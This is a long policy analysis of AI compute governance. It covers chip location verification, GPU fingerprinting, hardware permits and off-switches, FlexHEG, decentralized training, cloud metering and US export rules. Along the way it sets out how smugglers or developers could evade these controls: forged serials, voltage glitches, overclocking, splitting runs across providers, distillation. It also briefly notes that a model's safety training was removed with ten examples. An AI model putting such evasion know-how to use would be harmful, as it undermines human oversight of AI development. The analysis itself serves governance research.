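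Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in inspections as highly effective, while CSET rejects them as insecure. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a place such as a nearby US embassy. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from another country in time. Random selection also gives the method some power. If an owner has diverted a tenth of a large stock, a request for 20 chips has an 88% chance of including at least one diverted chip (1 − 0.9²⁰). But the owner might send a different chip with a forged serial number, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. An embassy with the equipment to check the chip's key could catch the substitution, so the disagreement may be largely about how chips are checked after they arrive.

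### A fingerprint in place of a key

A laboratory might extract a chip's key with tools such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes, according to Tee and Happel (2026) in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They propose to identify each GPU by small physical differences that arise in manufacturing, which a smuggler cannot copy to another machine as easily as a key.

The idea has a precedent in research on online tracking. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) shows how a website can distinguish graphics processors (GPUs) of the same model. A GPU's parallel computing units differ slightly in speed. The website has the GPU draw a series of points and gives a slow task to one unit at a time, so each drawing takes as long as that unit takes to finish. The list of times serves as a fingerprint.

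In Tee and Happel's scheme, the manufacturer would run a fingerprinting program on every chip before sale and record the results. The program makes the GPU's processors race to increment a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. A landmark would later send the chip a request to run the program again, and would check both the fingerprint and how long the reply took. Each request would include a different starting number, or *seed*, which changes the result, so that the owner couldn't reuse an old answer. The manufacturer would therefore have to record results for many seeds in advance.

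They tested the program on 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs rented from a cloud service, running it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds. They used eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, although with so few chips the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

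These results are promising, but 24 chips is a very small fleet. If the single-run accuracy stayed the same, a check of 100,000 chips would misidentify about 1,200. Accuracy would probably fall, because more of the fingerprints would resemble each other. Tee and Happel expect a larger system to need more fingerprints for each chip. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport and changes in temperature.

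Timing may be the harder problem. The fingerprinting program takes about 2.9 seconds to run, and the landmark has to subtract that time before it can estimate the distance. At fibre speed, each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 100 km. A smuggler who made the program run 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, would gain 29 ms and could hide the chip 2,900 km farther away. The scheme also fails if someone can simulate a chip well enough to produce its answers without it. Tee and Happel's answer is to keep many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who has defeated the known ones might still face an unfamiliar one.

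*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes another way to tie a particular GPU to a location on the network without the manufacturer's key. The method works on a consumer graphics card and needs no special access to the machine. Neither approach yet provides as much assurance as a key in an unopened chip. For now, a fingerprint seems more useful as a second check, because a smuggler who has extracted the key would have to defeat the fingerprint too.

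### Offline chips, shell companies and remote users

A ping works only if the chip can respond. Some data centres are *air-gapped*, meaning their owners keep them disconnected from outside networks for security, so chips there cannot respond. Neither can chips in a crate or a warehouse, and Avellar and Grunewald note that pings therefore cannot detect diversion in transit. A smuggler could evade pings by never connecting the chips to the internet.

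A regulator can investigate any chip that doesn't respond to pings, but it needs a list of the chips that should respond. Brass and Aarne recommend a central registry for this purpose. The registry would show that a chip was missing, but not where it had gone. Legitimate air-gapped sites would need physical inspections, so pings would have no cost advantage there.

A chip's location is also weak evidence of who benefits from it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass the same location check in both cases, and a Chinese company could rent it over the internet without moving it.

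Supporters can fairly reply that no single check has to do everything. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters search company filings for hidden owners before a sale, and they treat who uses a chip as a separate matter from where it is. Ownership checks and location checks overlap only in part. If a shell company in Malaysia buys chips and ships them to China, the buyer's paperwork may look fine, but the chips will fail their pings. If the company keeps the chips in Malaysia and lets a banned firm use them remotely, the chips will pass, and only a check on the company or its customers could reveal the arrangement. Smugglers who learn this may well switch from moving chips to renting them out.

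Tech Policy Press also argued that tracking chips in real time was "simply not feasible at scale", because it would need vast infrastructure and intensive verification. This part of its objection is weaker now that engineers have built a rudimentary version for NVIDIA's H100 and NVIDIA has developed its own. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical commentary from November 2026, accepts that a tracking network is feasible but criticizes its security.

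CSET considered three places to put the code that signs the reply. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure, while new hardware is the most secure but wouldn't help with chips already in use. CSET chose firmware as a compromise. Its plan would use the chip's trusted execution environment, a protected area that not every controlled chip has. R Street objects that opening a new communication path into this area would defeat its purpose, and that the plan's 39 to 500 landmark servers would also be targets.

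Any new code in a chip's most trusted layer may contain flaws, so the danger is real, but R Street probably overstates it. An H100 already signs random numbers for distant verifiers when it attests to its firmware, and the host computer carries the messages, so a ping need not expose the protected area to the internet any more than attestation already does. An attacker who floods the landmarks with traffic can slow their replies and cause false alarms, but cannot make a distant chip look close. Taking control of a landmark would be much more serious, since it would let the attacker pass off smuggled chips as legitimate.

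Opponents of location verification have also raised privacy concerns. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports a bill to require verification, replies that a ping would not show what model a chip was training or what data it was processing, and that chip operators already monitor each GPU's temperature and power use. An approximate location does reveal less about the work than temperature and power readings do, but it may reveal more about an owner such as a military laboratory that wants to keep the location of its computers secret.

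### From an option to a condition of sale

By December 2025, NVIDIA had built and privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). The software relied on the confidential computing features of NVIDIA's GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald describe the method as a ping, in which the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that NVIDIA runs.

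Customers could choose whether to install the software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that smugglers would not volunteer. Honest operators had a reason to want it unrelated to export controls, because it collected data from all of a customer's GPUs and displayed their condition on one dashboard.

NVIDIA released the service, named Fleet Intelligence, to data-centre customers in May 2026. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that it was free and covered the Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips. However, Voltgrid News reports that, according to NVIDIA, the signed evidence behind Fleet Intelligence is available only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An operator could presumably monitor Hopper chips with the tool but would have weaker evidence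 of where those chips were.

The tool became less optional in the autumn. NVIDIA reportedly began to require cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to gain official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning companies outside the US whose main business is renting out GPUs. It described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. By one estimate, smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

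Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA did not say in the announcement when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a provider that refused. NVIDIA also did not say whether BIS would receive location data outside an audit. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects consequences especially for NVIDIA's partners in Malaysia and Singapore.

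Congress had not yet passed the Chip Security Act, which would make location verification compulsory, so the new requirement depends on NVIDIA's position in the market. NVIDIA makes the chips, issues their keys and runs the servers that time the replies, and it can refuse to supply a provider that does not cooperate. That threat is strong for a cloud company that hopes to buy the next generation of chips, but much weaker for a front company that already has its chips and never intends to order again. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so it does not cover firms that buy GPUs for their own use, although NVIDIA says it will continue to check at customers' sites that products are where they are allowed to be.

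## Can a chip limit what it is used for?

A chip that passes every location check can still be used for forbidden work in a permitted building. Engineers have therefore proposed chips that would restrict the work itself, by stopping or slowing down past some limit. Most of these designs have not been built, but NVIDIA once sold a simple version to ordinary customers.

### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

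In early 2021, gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many. Mining meant computing huge numbers of hashes in the hope of earning new coins, and gaming cards could do this profitably. That February, NVIDIA released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the pattern of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half, while games still ran at full speed. NVIDIA wanted to keep the cards for gamers, and it also had a new line of processors to sell to miners.

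An NVIDIA spokesman said that the driver, the chip and the firmware checked one another, which was supposed to prevent anyone from removing the limit. Within a few weeks, the company released a test driver that accidentally left the limit off. It introduced a revised limiter in May 2021 and extended it to other gaming cards. Mining software recovered part of the lost speed within months and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

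NVIDIA was in a favourable position because it designed the hardware, held the signing keys and had to detect only one fixed algorithm, and its opponents were mostly programmers without laboratories. The limiter may still have served its commercial purpose, since even a few months of slower mining made the cards less attractive to miners. A rule against training a dangerous AI model would have to last longer and withstand opponents with more money.

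### Arithmetic and purpose

Hardware can separate permitted from forbidden uses only where the computations differ. NVIDIA could write its rule because Ethereum mining had a recognisable pattern, but most misuse of AI has none. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system. Someone who wants to repair the weaknesses could run exactly the same computation as someone who wants to exploit them.

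AI chips mostly multiply and add numbers. An unusually high share of these operations can help distinguish AI from other scientific computing, but it does not show what the AI is for. A designer who wants an automatic limit must therefore choose a *proxy*, something measurable that tends to accompany the danger, such as the number of operations or the speed of the links between chips. The alternative is to let a person decide which chips may run.

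### Counting operations

The H100 already has counters for its floating-point operations, memory accesses and link traffic. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point for a limit but the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access them and NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

A count of one chip's operations is little help in telling what the chip is used for. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Split evenly among 10,000 chips, that is 10²¹ each. A chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs that many in about 23 days, whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. The limit has to apply to the model, so the chips must track which operations were used to train it.

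Petrie and colleagues propose that each chip attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result. Suppose chip A spends 3 units of computation on a result, and chips B and C each use that result and spend 2 units more. The model took 7 units in total, but if B and C each report 5, adding their reports gives 10 because A's 3 units are counted twice. The receipts must therefore record where each contribution came from.

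Receipts could also help a developer prove that it did not run a large training job. A thousand chips at the speed above can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. If receipts for harmless jobs account for 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at most about 10²³ is left for anything hidden. This works only if the developer has declared all its chips. A developer might also do some of the computation elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues think this problem is probably solvable, but they list it as open.

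### Permits that expire

*Offline licensing* leaves the decision to a person. A chip works at full speed only while it has a valid signed permit, which it checks itself. The permit could be delivered on a storage device, so the scheme also covers disconnected chips that pings cannot reach. Ansari describes a version from RAND, an American research institute, in which an expired permit cuts a GPU to 1% of its performance. At that speed, a three-month training run would take 25 years. Intel has sold a similar scheme, Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of their processors.

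Permits are harder to evade than a remote stop command, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block the command, but cannot forge a permit. The regulator can also refuse to renew a permit for reasons that no chip could detect, such as a fraudulent purchase. But permits give whoever signs them great power over other people's computers, and many governments would resist that.

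Petrie (2024) estimated in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that a firmware update could add offline licensing to existing chips within a year. The chips would need to check firmware signatures, reject old firmware versions and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three features.

Firmware is also a single point of attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how an attacker can disturb a chip's voltage while it checks a signature, making the chip accept an invalid one. The equipment may be expensive, and the attack may be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Because firmware is vulnerable, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) treats firmware permits as an extra precaution for exports to risky destinations and proposes a dedicated security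 module for later chips.

### Ten thousand off-switches

A later design would spread the permit check across the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of independent *security blocks*, each controlling some small but essential circuit, such as a switch that sends data left or right. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
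2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority that issues permits.
3. The authority signs a permit for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation uses one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its circuit and the chip's calculations fail.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same permit twice. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks, and each block received two permits a day, they would use about 36 trillion permits in five years. The chance that a new 128-bit number would match any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

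The circuits would take up little space. Checking a signature requires about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is tight, because smartcards and payment terminals need considerable extra circuitry to resist attacks that measure or disturb their power supply. Even if these defences made each block five times larger, the blocks would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors.

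Issuing the permits also looks manageable. A cluster of 100,000 chips would contain a billion blocks. If each block needed two permits a day, the authority would have to sign about 23,000 permits a second, which a few ordinary servers could do.

This design is attractive because an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The blocks contain only a public key, so there is no secret to extract. Having many blocks does not help if they all share a flaw, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs on each chip. It also does not help if someone steals the authority's private key and starts issuing permits. If the authority permanently lost all copies of its keys, every chip would stop for good. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign together.

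### Limits on links between chips

Slow links between chips would make them much less useful for training large models, but no worse for small jobs. BIS has asked for comment on a proposal to keep communication between a chip and any others outside its authorised group below 1 GB per second. The links between H100s in one server carry up to 900 GB per second.

If a model has 100 billion parameters and each parameter's update takes two bytes, one full exchange is 200 GB. This takes 200 seconds at 1 GB per second and less than a second at 900 GB per second. In conventional training, the chips exchange updates at every step, often every few seconds, so the slower link would leave them idle most of the time.

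O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links could also limit how many chips a developer can connect, because each chip could reject connections from outside its group. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would prevent frontier training while still allowing legitimate supercomputing.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious design is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, programmable *guarantee processor*, which handles everything that enters or leaves the chip. The rules are software on this processor, so whoever controls them can change them without replacing the hardware. A rule might require a permit for training runs above a certain size, or let a trained model leave the device only if it is encrypted for another FlexHEG device. If someone tries to open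 the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

Under the scheme proposed by Petrie and colleagues, control over the rules could rest with anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states that must sign changes together. The guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months or so and block the chip if it doesn't receive one. To limit this power over owners, the scheme could instead let an out-of-date device keep some basic rights permanently, such as working in clusters too small to be dangerous. But nobody could reliably fix a loophole in a permanent rule.

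The designers have become more modest. An early *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that there be no viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device. David Dalrymple, who developed the original idea, wanted chips to enforce the rules without any authority knowing who owned them or where they were. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that key parts of this were probably infeasible, at least at first. They expected early devices to need occasional inspections, which would require a register of owners and locations.

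*Interim Report*, an earlier report by the same researchers (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), describes work on a prototype made of off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Ansari notes that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but is also a single point of failure. The processor would handle all the chip's traffic, and it is still unknown how much this would slow the chip.

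### How close these designs are to use

In April 2026, Ansari compared and rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. The ratings come from one author's reading of the published literature rather than from tests or a panel of experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious assessment.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
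|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or a system in use | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Ping-based location checks, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip counting, hardware permits, off-switches, FlexHEG |
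| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | Link limits inside the chip, joint approval of training runs by several states |

None of the mechanisms that can be deployed now is a limit built into a chip. Ansari also found that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty tend to be the least mature. These include on-chip counting, off-switches and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Physical inspection is an exception, because it would be central to a treaty and is already possible.

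New hardware takes years to develop and deploy. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to build sufficiently secure mechanisms, and Ansari cites a further 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Such rules are practical to impose because a few firms make most advanced chips, and Ansari expects that concentration to end sometime between 2032 and 2036. If it ends in 2032, only the fastest programme would finish in time.

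Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range using a different method. They allow 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. Adding equipment to existing chips would be quicker, but the equipment would probably be easier to detach.

### Training over slow links

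Limiting the speed of links between chips works only if developers need fast links. *Agora* (2026), which presents a method for training models over the internet, describes conventional training as relying on fast links in a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one operator. Researchers are now trying to train models without any of these.

Developers can let each group of chips work alone for longer before it exchanges updates. The chips that trained INTELLECT-1, which were spread across several continents, exchanged updates once every 38 minutes. On that schedule, the 200-second exchange in the earlier example would add only about 9% to the training time. Developers can also compress the updates. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections with updates compressed more than 146 times. The same compression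 would cut the 200-second exchange to less than 1.4 seconds.

Each group of chips would usually still need enough memory for the whole model, but this requirement can be weakened too. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model over the internet on 16 separate GPUs, each with 48 GB of memory, without training the full model on every GPU. The model performed comparably to centrally trained ones.

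Training runs conducted over the internet are still small. The largest had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as Grok 4, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training computation has grown about fivefold a year, which puts these runs a little over four years behind. The later *Covenant-72B* was the largest collaborative run of its kind. But even if it had used 10 trillion tokens of training data, it would have needed only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4.

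Large companies may weaken the link limit sooner than volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that developers have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre. They have good reason to continue, because a single site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that large training runs do not need one contiguous site. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a worry that governments may also find it harder to track who owns which chips if companies abandon giant sites.

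Slow-link training weakens the other designs much less. A chip without a permit stops wherever its neighbours are, and signed receipts can travel over the internet with the updates they describe. Both designs still fail if the developer uses chips without such a mechanism, and millions of those already exist. Petrie and colleagues also point out that a developer could train several specialised models separately and combine them later. The separate runs would exchange little data, so the receipts might make one large system look like several small models.

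### More capability from fewer operations

Limits on the number of operations used in training become weaker as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, then after four years a developer limited to 10²⁵ FLOP could train a model that would originally have needed 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The actual rate of progress is hard to measure, but algorithms are clearly becoming more efficient. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it said rivalled leading systems at a fraction of the cost, despite American restrictions on its access to chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that the Qwen3.5 models of February 2026 included small versions for people to run on their own machines.

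Developers can also get around a training limit by using computation that it does not count. Ansari describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays below the limit. The limit would cover the teacher only if it applied to unreleased models as well as released ones. Letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question can also improve its performance without more training.

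Some dangerous changes need hardly any computation. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. No plausible limit on operations would prevent that. With FlexHEG, the authorities could lower the threshold through an update, but a threshold low enough to cover small dangerous models would also cover much university and business work.

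### Agreements with imperfect limits

Petrie and colleagues, who designed FlexHEG, accept much of this. They write that it could govern only the most computation-intensive AI, and that intelligence agencies would still have to look for terrorists who have a modest number of ordinary chips. They also expect inspections and rewards for whistleblowers to supply information that the chips cannot. They argue that rival states might accept limits on the largest training runs if FlexHEG let each check that the others were complying.

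For this purpose, the chips may not need to enforce anything. Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking past use, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. A promise about future use requires more, because a state could break it openly. The enclosure would then have to disable the chip before anyone could remove the limit.

Even imperfect checks could make cheating less attractive. Petrie and colleagues report a simple model in which an agreement between states is stable if early detection keeps a cheating state's chance of winning the race at or below 75%. The states must also believe that the risk of catastrophe without coordination is at least 10%, and must not value victory at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

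A rough calculation gives nearly the same boundary. If the agreement is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0, then cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a state would be almost indifferent. If earlier detection cut the chance of winning from 75% to 60%, cheating would be worth only 0.81. If later detection raised it to 90%, cheating would be worth 1.22 and the agreement would probably fail. Governments would disagree about all of these numbers, but the calculation shows why a mechanism that only speeds up detection could be valuable.

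The number of chips involved also helps inspectors. Ansari argues that even a state with specialised laboratories could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one, and would be more likely to plant a weakness during design or manufacture. Inspectors would therefore have to check factories and take apart sample chips, as well as visit data centres.

This reply is persuasive for states that have agreed to a limit and will admit inspectors. It is much weaker for smuggled chips, whose owners have made no such agreement. A state that can make its own advanced chips could also leave the agreement by making them without the mechanism, though other states might notice the new factories before the chips were ready.

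## What can a cloud provider enforce?

Most of the limits that engineers have proposed for chips do not exist yet, but a cloud provider can already stop a customer's work almost at once. The rented chips stay in the provider's building, so the provider knows who is paying, how many chips are running and for how long. It can refuse an order or close an account without any new hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) compares this position to that of a bank. Governments rely on banks to check who their customers are and to question suspicious payments. The comparison also suggests that a developer with its own data centre escapes a provider's checks, much as someone who deals only in cash escapes a bank's.

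### Checking who the customer is

Providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, card details and login IP addresses. Customers can fake much of this, which hardly matters when a student rents one GPU. Very few customers want tens of thousands of chips, so a provider can investigate each of those customers thoroughly. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the *enhanced due diligence* that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns a corporate customer.

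These checks should stop a banned company that uses its own name, and they may stop one that hides behind a shell company. They don't show what a customer runs on the provider's computers. Ansari also points out that a customer rejected by one provider can split its order among several others.

### Metering

Providers record chip-hours for billing, and a customer can hardly falsify records that the provider makes. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. With 30,000 chips, that is about 96 days. The provider would certainly notice a customer this large, since the bill would be roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

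A provider can calculate only an upper limit on a customer's computation from the bill. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 69 million chip-hours could yield up to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer in the example achieves 40% of that, while another customer with the same bill might leave the chips idle half the time. The provider can still use the limit to clear customers of suspicion, because nobody can train a 10²⁶ FLOP model at that precision in fewer than 28 million H100-hours.

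Ansari describes a proposal in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. They could do this without looking at the customer's code or data.

### Telling training from other work

A company that runs a popular chatbot could receive the same bill as one that trains a new model. A provider can tell them apart by looking at power use and network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks and exchange data with each other in regular patterns, but send little to the internet. A chatbot has to communicate with its users all the time. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that the providers often already collect such data to improve their service.

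The main evidence that software can sort jobs in this way comes from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Researchers trained classifiers on these data to distinguish AI jobs across ten model architectures, and the classifiers were right 95% of the time. But the researchers who assembled such data mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything. A commercial cloud has more varied customers, some of whom may have a reason to hide what they are running.

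Even 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs that the law requires it to report. A classifier that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would catch nine or ten of these runs, but would also flag about 50 other jobs. Only about one flag in six would be correct, and each of the others might lead a regulator to investigate a customer who had done nothing wrong.

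A customer can disguise a training run, though this usually slows it down. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Power readings alone could also give false alarms, since a climate simulation can draw a lot of power for a long time too, but Ansari found no published study of how often they do.

Heim and colleagues would therefore use classification as one step in an investigation. Customers would declare what they were doing, software would compare the declaration with the measurements, and staff would follow up doubtful cases. This seems sensible, since classification is imperfect. But it would not show what data a model was being trained on, because providers normally cannot see inside a customer's work, and confidential computing hides it further.

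### Regional restrictions

A provider can choose the countries in which it offers its chips and block logins from all other countries. Software applies the block to each login, so this is a built-in rule in the strict sense. It is also one of the easier built-in rules to evade, because a customer in a blocked country can connect through a computer in a permitted country.

A customer's location, like a chip's, is weak evidence of who benefits from the work. An internet address doesn't show a person's nationality or the location of a customer's parent company's headquarters, which can matter under American rules. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* reports that the US Secretary of Commerce told the AI company Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic shut off access to the models.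 IAPS considers it unclear whether the legal powers behind the letter covered remote use.

### Suspension

A cloud provider's strongest measure is closing an account, and providers do this routinely. They can also slow a job, or hold it until the customer proves it has notified a regulator. Stopping a particular model is harder than stopping a customer, because the provider usually cannot tell which model a customer is running.

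Suspending an account prevents further work but does not undo work already done. Developers save copies of a model as they train it. If the provider in the example closed the account on day 90, a developer with a recent copy stored elsewhere would need only about 4.6 million more chip-hours to finish, or 7% of the total. Suspension is therefore much more effective when the provider detects the work early, and a customer can delay detection by using more than one provider.

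### One training run at ten providers

Suppose the developer splits its run evenly among ten providers, and the law requires a warning when a customer reaches a quarter of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | Each provider's records | All ten sets of records |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Duration | 96 days | 96 days |
| Chip-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| Computation | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Warning | Never | Day 24 |

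Each provider would see a large customer whose use never came near the threshold. Criminals split bank deposits in a similar way to keep each part below the amount the bank must report.

Someone would have to combine the records to notice the run. They would need a common unit for different types of chip, the dates of use and, most importantly, the name of each account's ultimate owner. If the developer opened the ten accounts through ten shell companies, adding up chip-hours by customer name would not reveal the run. Combined records would also raise false alarms, because a company with ten unrelated projects could have the same total.

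Network traffic might help to separate these cases, because the ten groups of chips would have to exchange updates over the internet. If the model had 100 billion parameters, and each group sent a 200 GB update every 38 minutes (the interval used for INTELLECT-1), each provider would see about 7.6 TB leave per day in regular bursts. Ten customers whose bursts coincided would look very suspicious, but only to someone who could compare all ten. The 146-fold compression reported for *Covenant-72B* would cut the traffic to about 52 GB a day, which a provider could easily miss.

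Providers have good reasons not to share customer records freely, because they compete with one another and the records can reveal a customer's business plans. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who the verifiers would be, why anyone should trust them and how they would keep the information secure. One answer is for providers to tell a regulator only the owner, the chip-hours and the dates, and to keep the detailed records themselves unless an investigation needs them.

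Voluntary reporting would not solve the problem. Two members of Congress introduced a bill in June 2026 that would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). But a provider can report only misuse it suspects, and none of the ten providers would have much reason to suspect any.

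### From Executive Order 14110 to the remote-access rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report plans for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters, at 10²⁰ operations a second with networking faster than 100 Gbit per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100 chips at their peak 16-bit rate. The example's 30,000-chip cluster would therefore have been too small to report, although it could complete a reportable run in 96 days, so the government would have depended on the developer to report the run.

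The order also called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to require this. The department had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari sees the order as evidence that a government can run such a reporting scheme, but nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to evade the scheme.

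Export controls had a separate gap because they did not treat providing computing power over a network as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided this in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one abroad. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies might have remote access to the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's supply of advanced AI computing power by about 60%.

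The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over such access. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the Senate referred it to committee. The two chambers' versions differ in which services they cover:

- The Senate's version covers only the rental of basic infrastructure, on which customers run their own software.
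- IAPS wants to add managed platforms, where the provider supplies the tools for training a model. Otherwise a banned company could train the same model by buying a different service.
- The House's version appears to extend to finished software used over the internet. That could let BIS control who may use an American chatbot.

In December 2026, the House added three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act, to its annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them.

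BIS acted without waiting for Congress, and its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule gets around the old opinion by regulating the chips instead of the cloud service. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Because the rule depends on chips moving abroad, it seems less suited to chips that never leave the United States, which is one reason the bill may still matter.

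"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a value of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. This is stricter than the 2023 order. If the chips in the ten-way split were H100s, each provider would have nearly four times the limit, and a Chinese developer would need to use at least 40 data centres to stay below it.

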